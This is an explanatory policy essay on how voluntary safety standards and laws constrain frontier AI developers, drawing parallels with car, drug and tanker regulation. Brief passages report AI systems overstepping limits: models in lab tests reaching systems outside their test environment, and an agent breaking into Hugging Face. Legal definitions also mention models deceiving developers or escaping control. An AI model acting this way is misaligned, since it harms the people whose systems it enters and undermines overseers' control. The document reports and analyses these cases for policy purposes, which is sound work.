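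NHTSA estimates that a lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45%. If everyone wore one, riskier driving would have to cause 82% more life-threatening crashes to cancel the benefit, since 1/0.55 is about 1.82. If only one driver in seven wore a belt, the direct benefit would be about 6%, and a small change in driving or traffic could hide it. Peltzman's data came from a period when few people used belts, which makes the lack of a visible benefit less surprising.

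His result was also fragile. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that modest changes to his statistical model could reverse it.

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts allowed a better test, because American states passed them at different times. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used this variation to separate the effect of belts from differences between drivers who choose to wear them and those who don't. They found that greater belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had estimated. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died as use rose, but they found no significant evidence of this. The laws raised belt use more where police could stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt.

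Drivers therefore seem to undo little of the benefit of seat belts. Frontier developers might undo more, as the labs do in Gan's racing model, because they compete for a large prize while a driver gains only a few minutes by going faster.

### Proving that medicines work

Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe. At first, they did not have to show that it worked, and they could start selling it if the agency raised no objection in time.

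Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe. After this, a 1962 American law required drug makers to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a new drug was effective, and to wait for the FDA's approval. The effectiveness requirement did not address thalidomide's problem, which was safety. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had already kept the drug off the American market under the old law.

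Under the efficacy requirement, the FDA reviewed drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Makers had been selling the ineffective drugs lawfully, and patients and doctors could not easily tell them from the rest. Leland thought a minimum quality standard could help in this kind of market.

In a 1973 study, Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 after it, and he attributed most of the fall to the law. He estimated that patients lost more from drugs that never appeared than they gained by avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

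One reply is that the number of new drugs is a poor measure of what patients lose, because some of the missing drugs would have been ineffective or little different from existing ones. Another is that innovation was slowing for other reasons. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs per dollar of research fell steeply in both countries, but more steeply in the United States. Some of the decline therefore had causes common to both countries, while the extra American decline is consistent with regulation substantially reducing the number of new drugs per dollar of research.

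Britain began with a voluntary scheme. From 1964, its drug industry agreed not to test or sell new medicines without clearance from an expert committee that had no legal powers. A statutory licensing system replaced the committee in 1971. As with the braking commitment, the firms were identifiable and the government was ready to legislate.

The American requirement affected foreign firms because the American market was large. A Swiss or British company that wanted to sell in the United States had to run trials that satisfied the FDA, and could then use the results elsewhere. Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States began to harmonise their requirements in 1990, which reduced duplication.

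### Double hulls for oil tankers

In March 1989, the single-hulled tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. A second hull leaves a space between the sea and the cargo, so a grounding or minor collision is less likely to release oil.

Few tankers had a second hull at the time. A second hull makes a ship more expensive to build and maintain, while most of the damage from a spill falls on people who do not own the ship. Public anger made double hulls more attractive to some companies, and Conoco announced in April 1990 that it would order double-hulled tankers. That August, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required double hulls on new tankers in American waters and phased out older single-hulled ships by size and age between 1995 and 2015.

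The long phase-in limited the cost, because owners could replace many ships near the end of their working lives. It also allowed some single-hulled tankers to keep trading for 25 years after the accident. In a 1996 economic study, Scott Brown and Ian Savage judged that the requirement would still cost more than the pollution it prevented.

The law applied to any tanker that called at an American port, whatever flag it flew. Foreign owners had to replace their ships or lose a very large market. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a similar requirement for new tankers in 1992, but it also accepted designs that gave equivalent protection. Governments moved up the retirement dates of older ships after the Erika spilled oil off France in 1999 and the Prestige spilled oil off Spain in 2002.

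In a 2011 study of accidents that the US Coast Guard had investigated, Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin found that double hulls reduced the average size of a spill by 62% in tanker accidents and by 20% in tank barge accidents.

Double hulls explain only part of the worldwide fall in large tanker spills, from about 25 a year in the 1970s to fewer than two in the 2010s. Most of the fall came before double hulls were common. Better navigation, stricter inspections and heavier liability for spills also contributed.

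### What frontier AI shares with these industries, and what it lacks

Twenty carmakers covered almost the whole American market, which made it possible to negotiate one commitment and publish every signatory's progress. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, and regulators know who they are, as they did with large drug companies.

Legal minimums are harder to enforce on AI developers abroad. Officials can turn away a car at customs or a tanker at a port, but a foreign developer can offer its model over the internet or release it with open weights. Although a law can still bar the developer from selling to large customers, it cannot keep a published model out of the country.

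The car, drug and shipping industries also have agreed measures of safety. Testers can see whether a car touches the test vehicle at 62 mph, and an inspector can check whether a ship has two hulls. A drug trial compares patients who receive a medicine with patients who do not. Bengio and colleagues found that AI developers' frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, so a law that required "safe" models would leave the developer or a court to decide what "safe" meant.

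These measures took time to develop. NHTSA began researching automatic braking in the 1990s and started testing systems for its ratings programme in 2010. When it wrote a binding standard in 2024, it could study years of test results and many equipped cars already on the market. Even so, it now thinks makers may miss the target it set.

Frontier AI also lacks the frequent small accidents that regulators can learn from. The United States had nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, enough for researchers to measure a gain of a few percentage points between generations of brakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Most of the paper's examples, such as biased hiring or leaked personal data, are little help in judging whether a safeguard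 would stop a catastrophe.

A clean record is weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. An industry with a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year would have an even chance of going 69 years without one. A standard that halved the risk would look no different from a useless one for decades. Grey and Segerie add that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, so precautions have to come first.

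Medicine is a partial precedent for assessing AI models before wide release, since regulators judge a drug on trials before it reaches most patients. But a drug trial measures the outcome that matters, such as recovery or death, in a limited number of volunteers. An AI developer can test whether a model helps with a dangerous task, but it cannot cause a small catastrophe to find out whether its safeguards would work.

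## What frontier AI developers have adopted voluntarily

Frontier AI has no agreed measure of safety, so its voluntary standards are mostly promises about how developers will behave. Companies have made such promises since 2023, long enough to see which ones they kept and which they changed when keeping them became burdensome.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy of the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on each model, research risks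 to society, and use AI to address major social problems. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

The voluntary commitments to the White House required little of the companies that joined. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the text is often too vague to establish what would count as keeping a promise. For example, companies agreed to empower their trust and safety teams without specifying what power the teams would have. The promise to protect model weights also applied to companies that barely develop models.

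At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise that each would publish a safety framework stating the level of risk at which it would stop developing or deploying a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published one and six that promised to but had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. A third of these 18 companies missed the part of the pledge that is easiest to check. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

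### Which promises companies kept

Wang and colleagues split the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text. Two researchers separately searched public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each of the 16 companies. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Scores varied more between promises than between companies.

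| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every type of risk listed | 2 of 16 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
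| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 |

The highest-ranked promises took companies almost no extra effort. A company that describes its model's abilities is also advertising the model, and all 16 companies met the second promise by belonging to the same government-run consortium. Companies did much worse on promises that required them to give outsiders information or give their own staff more authority.

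Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17%. That figure probably understates companies' security measures, because publishing their details can weaken them. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for why eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since a reward works only if people know about it.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. As with Responsible Care in the chemical industry, this does not show that membership caused the gap. The members are among the largest developers, and all six were among the first seven companies to sign the commitments. The scores also do not show what companies would have done without the pledge. The 2023 commitments fit the pattern of low demands with wide adoption, and there was little visible compliance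 with the few demanding promises among them.

### What the safety frameworks promise

The frameworks that followed Seoul are more specific. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

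The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Eight of the companies also appear in the earlier study.

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Score for its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (DeepMind for the framework) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

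The two columns use different tests, so the drop from one to the other does not mean that companies became less careful. The companies rank in a similar order in both, but that order is not very robust. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators and covers much more than the frameworks, ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

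Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark, so low scores were to be expected. A company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, which is a better guide to what is feasible. Some of those commitments come from companies outside the five leading developers, though, and may be easier to make, because a company that is years away from building a dangerous model gives up nothing by promising to stop when it has one.

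The frameworks are strongest on procedure. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. They are much weaker on what the decision should be. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and the median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. Most companies say only that they may consider a pause. OpenAI's framework leaves all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

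These scores cover companies' written commitments, which some companies did not follow. For example, xAI had promised to share its evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them.

### Promises that became weaker

In the examples where firms chose whether to adopt a fixed standard, a firm that found it too strict dropped out. A developer that writes its own framework can instead loosen it and remain an adopter. If it does, the number of adopters stays the same while strictness falls.

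xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. xAI's draft of February 2025 included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. A commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards also became a statement that xAI may give outside testers fuller versions of its publications.

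The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework merged two cyber capability thresholds into one and removed their numerical benchmarks. The previous version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI dangerously accelerating AI research. The new version refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates.

Some of these changes may have been sensible. An early threshold may turn out to be in the wrong place, and a company can simplify its public document while improving its internal practice. But neither company clearly justified the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether they were corrections or retreats from earlier commitments. In xAI's case, the timing makes a retreat look more likely.

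### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some frameworks also allow a company to lower its safeguards in response to rivals' conduct, without revising the framework. GovAI traces how these clauses spread. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, the company widened this to any case in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks with some version of the clause in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April.

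The clauses differ in how much they allow. OpenAI says it would announce any reduction, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and act only if the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic said it would also press for American regulation. Meta built its clause into the threshold, which a model reaches only if it would "uniquely enable" a dangerous act. If a rival's model already makes the act possible, Meta's limit may never apply.

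To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not increase the total risk. GovAI doubts that companies can do this reliably. In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That decision is a rare public example of a developer accepting a burdensome precaution under its framework before it was sure the framework required it.

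Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards in response to competitors do the least harm when the overall risk depends on the least careful developer. But some harms, such as those from bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so they increase when another company lowers its safeguards.

The earlier example of five developers shows how the clauses could erode safety when risks add up. If each developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, the total yearly risk is 4.9%. If one dropped its safeguards, its own risk rose to 4%, and the others then matched it one at a time, the total would rise with each step.

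| Developers with weak safeguards | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 10.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 15.9% |
| 5 | 18.5% |

Each developer might consider its own addition of less than three percentage points small, but together they almost quadruple the risk. OpenAI's rule requires it to stay more careful than the rival, which would slow this process. GovAI finds it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

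### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy came closest to a strict standard that a company would follow alone. With an exception for emergencies, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, it published a third version, which removed the unilateral commitments to pause.

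Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, explained the change at length. Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would be less able to do useful safety research.

The argument against pausing alone is strongest if the overall risk depends on which company first builds far more capable AI, because a careless company is more likely to get there first if a careful one pauses. The argument is weaker if every developer adds to the danger. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still lowers the risk somewhat, but it bears the burden while everyone benefits. A company might therefore drop a promise to slow down even if keeping it would do some good.

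Critics say Anthropic abandoned its promise as the company became more likely to have to keep it. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described Anthropic as "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the February decision and accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. Anthropic was open about the change, but nothing in a voluntary policy could have prevented it.

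Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had nevertheless delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

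The delay is a stricter measure than anything most developers have promised, but only Anthropic took it, for six weeks and at its own discretion. It therefore gives rivals less assurance than a binding commitment would. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's restraint can still spread if rivals see it and respond, but six weeks gives them little time, particularly as Anthropic has not promised to delay again.

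### Access for the government before release

The American government has also had to choose between a strict voluntary standard and one that more companies might accept. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order establishing a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order provides for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. In PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the founder of an advisory firm says Trump was due to sign the 90-day version in late May but held off after the industry objected.

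If a standard's value is its strictness times its adoption, requiring a month of testing access is better than requiring 90 days only if more than three times as many developers adopt it. That would be hard to achieve in an industry with so few developers. But the first weeks of testing probably reveal more than the last ones, so a month may be more than a third as valuable as 90 days.

Companies must also know what a standard requires before they can adopt it or expect one another to follow it. In August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. But the government kept its rulebook private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, and smaller labs were unhappy about it.

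### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is public and fits on one page. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, a company that develops and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
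2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the response.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document has no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and does not identify the auditors. Business Standard points out that it also does not prescribe a common testing method.

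The accord requires more of some signatories than of others. The table shows how Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks that five signatories had in force before the accord, on the criteria most similar to the accord's.

| Developer | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
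| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |

Parts of the accord repeat what OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised, but Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had promised very little of it in their frameworks. The accord therefore goes beyond existing policy, although hiring an auditor and forming a committee cost far less than delaying a model.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the first draft of the accord. The idea came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then helped gather support among the guests at the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it.

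The companies had several of the usual motives for adopting a voluntary standard. The demands were modest, and each company could see its main rivals signing at the same time. The industry was also under pressure because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. The chemical industry created its Responsible Care program in similar circumstances after the Bhopal disaster.

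The companies may have agreed to the accord partly to avoid legislation, since the idea came out of a conversation with a leading legislator. But the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and Zuckerberg called the accord a start. The immediate threat of a federal law was also weak, because Trump had already resisted calls for new rules and said that AI companies should police themselves.

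Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. The chief executives of the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times. Microsoft and Amazon do have their own safety frameworks. The accord offers signatories no exclusive benefits, and companies that stayed out face no penalty.

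### What the signatories have done since

In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the group met the six companies and the White House published a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates. xAI signed the accord, but the list names SpaceX, as Elon Musk runs both.

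| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to have independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The dates make compliance with the accord easier to check. Anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has announced its plan, and a company that has hired an auditor has good reason to say so. Public deadlines seem to have helped with automatic braking, where several car makers rushed to meet the target in the final year.

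It is less clear what the auditors will achieve. Companies are to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards being audited are internal, so an auditor could approve two companies with very different standards. Outside audits of Responsible Care's members probably achieved little for the same reason. The commitment on board committees is also soft. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), companies "will aim to" have the committees meet.

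Even perfect compliance with the accord would leave developers free to race, which is why Gan's model shows only a limited benefit from it.

### Common thresholds

The companies could make the accord stricter by using their regular meetings to agree on how much risk is too much. They could start with the common thresholds that Anterola, Ball and colleagues proposed in July 2026, which set limits for cyber and biological misuse based on expected harm. A developer would then compare its model with a fixed level instead of a rival's model. This would remove the main justification for lowering safeguards in response to a rival and make it harder for a company to change its own threshold unnoticed.

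The Frontier Model Forum has suggested that shared practices may be useful, because risk could creep upward if companies compare themselves with one another. But GovAI notes that it is still unclear what those practices should be. The Forum has also warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors keep weaker safeguards.

That disadvantage would fall first on the developer with the most capable model, since it would reach a threshold before its rivals. The developers whose agreement matters most would therefore risk the most by signing, unless they expected the others to stop at the same point. Expected harm is also hard to estimate for events that have never happened, so two companies could agree to the same threshold and disagree about whether a model had crossed it. A common threshold would need a common way to estimate expected harm, and probably an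 evaluator that the company being tested did not choose.

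## What the law requires of frontier AI developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law that applies to frontier AI developers. These laws mostly require developers to document their precautions, follow certain procedures and report accidents. No legislature has set a level of risk that a model may not exceed, and developers have not agreed on one themselves.

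| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
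| Central duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | As in California | As in California, with a yearly outside audit | Evaluate models, and assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | Attorney General | European Commission's AI Office |
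| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The three state laws

The state laws share most of their wording. All three concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

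A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of models it uses only internally. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them.

Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents and publishing basic facts about a new model. But the main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a company that spent heavily on training but earned less than $500 million a year could neglect these duties without risking those fines. California's legislators acknowledged, in the text reproduced by AGORA, that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

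No one in California routinely inspects frontier developers. Companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and only the Attorney General can sue them. The state therefore relies on what companies and their employees disclose. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing employees responsible for managing safety risks if they tell the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections should make violations easier to detect, since most of the evidence is inside the company.

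SB 53 is weaker than some earlier proposals. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had written a stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt to reach similar goals through transparency instead of rules on how developers operate. An early version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis records that legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and that Anthropic supported the bill.

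New York amended its law to match California's more closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains, but the law still goes further in some respects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which large developers pay for. The office can write rules and may consider requiring more reporting. To develop or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement with this office, which serves as a registration rather than a safety licence and identifies only the company, its main owners and its contacts.

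Illinois added the audits that California had dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law only if that law also requires independent audits.

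Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states' frontier AI laws together amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. If so, the strictest state largely determines what developers must do nationwide.

### Complying with a self-written framework

A developer can meet much of what the state laws require by keeping promises it chose itself. Suppose one company promises in its safety framework to withhold any model that scores too high on a test of biological weapons knowledge until outside experts approve its safeguards, while another promises only to consider such scores. If both release a high-scoring model without outside approval, only the first has broken its framework and risks a fine.

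Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would not change this. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any departures and assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to judge whether the thresholds are in the right place or the safeguards are strong enough. Responsible Care's audits had a similar limit, and researchers found no clear benefit from them.

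The laws make it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A large developer has to publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons. Under SB 53, xAI would have had to justify removing its danger thresholds in 2025. But the duty would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitments to pause, since Anthropic gave its reasons anyway.

The duty to report incidents also has gaps. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes how an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. But under the state laws, an event is an incident only if it causes death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, or if a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic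 risk. A break-in that injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion might not qualify unless such deception played a part.

The EU's duty is broader. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text, which requires developers to test their most advanced models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms those models could cause. A European regulator could therefore find a developer's safeguards inadequate even if the developer kept every promise in its framework.

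The EU AI Act does not say how much mitigation is enough, so the AI Office would have no agreed measure of safety to cite when trying to show that a company had done too little. The European duty is still closer to a legal minimum for safety than the American ones, but how close depends on what the AI Office is willing to argue.

### What a breach costs

The fines in the state laws are small for the companies they cover. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $185 million a day, so California's highest fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

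If following a company's framework delayed a release by a week, and the delay cost the company a tenth of that week's revenue, about $130 million, a company that cared only about money would accept a $1 million fine rather than wait, even if the Attorney General were certain to catch it. A court might count several violations, and a lawsuit could hurt the company's reputation more than its finances, but companies that worry about their reputation probably need the law least.

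Under the European Commission's *Article 101* (2026), by contrast, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about eleven days' revenue. In the same example, waiting a week would be worthwhile if the chance of the maximum fine were at least about 6%. That threshold would be higher for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because the Act bases the fine on the previous year's turnover.

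Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can restrict a model's access to the European market too. Losing that market could cost a large developer more than the fine.

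### A voluntary code behind a binding duty

The AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks but leaves most of the method open. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to mitigate them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, but the safety chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, as Houthoff's *AI Act* explains.

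A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission announced closer scrutiny of such companies. The Code therefore reduces a weakness of open-access standards, which is that a firm can refuse one and do nothing instead. The Code is also quicker to update than a statute.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The prospect of legal enforcement may explain why Mistral AI signed, since it had earlier failed to publish the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit. It may also have signed because, as a European company, it had little hope of avoiding European law.

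Of the two main standards of this period, Meta signed only the White House accord, which has no penalties, while its rivals Microsoft and Amazon signed only the Code. The number of standards a company has signed is therefore a poor guide to its attitude to safety unless one also knows what each one commits it to.

The AI Office began enforcement in late August 2026 by asking developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the letters were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests.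 If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

Whether the Code works will depend on what happens to companies that fall short. Researchers and campaign groups have urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. But most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump threatened Europe with "a very big price" after it announced a fine on Google under a different law. Developers may reasonably expect the Commission to hesitate, which would make a penalty less likely, whatever the maximum is.

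One standard could also satisfy several laws. Illinois bill SB 3444 would treat developers as meeting part of the bill's requirements if they agreed to be bound by the safety rules adopted under the EU's AI Act. This would save developers from duplicating work, but any weakness in those rules would also affect Illinois.

### Voluntary testing and export controls

The American government has combined voluntary and compulsory measures in a less orderly way. Trump's order of June 2026 set up the voluntary testing scheme and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may provide to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the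 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

The voluntary scheme has some of the force that an ordinary pledge lacks, because developers know that officials can stop a release if a developer ignores their concerns. Officials can also act on one model within days, whereas legislators may take years to write a rule.

Because the rulebook is private, a company can't be sure that officials will hold its rivals to the same precautions. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political favour. If giving officials early access can lead to a ban, a developer has a reason to show them as little as it can.

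### Auditors who judge the safeguards

A federal proposal would make auditors assess the quality of a developer's framework as well as whether the developer follows it, so a developer that fully followed a weak framework could still receive a bad report. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by two members of the House of Representatives, proposes that large developers hire a licensed verification organisation to review them every six months. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would issue the licences.

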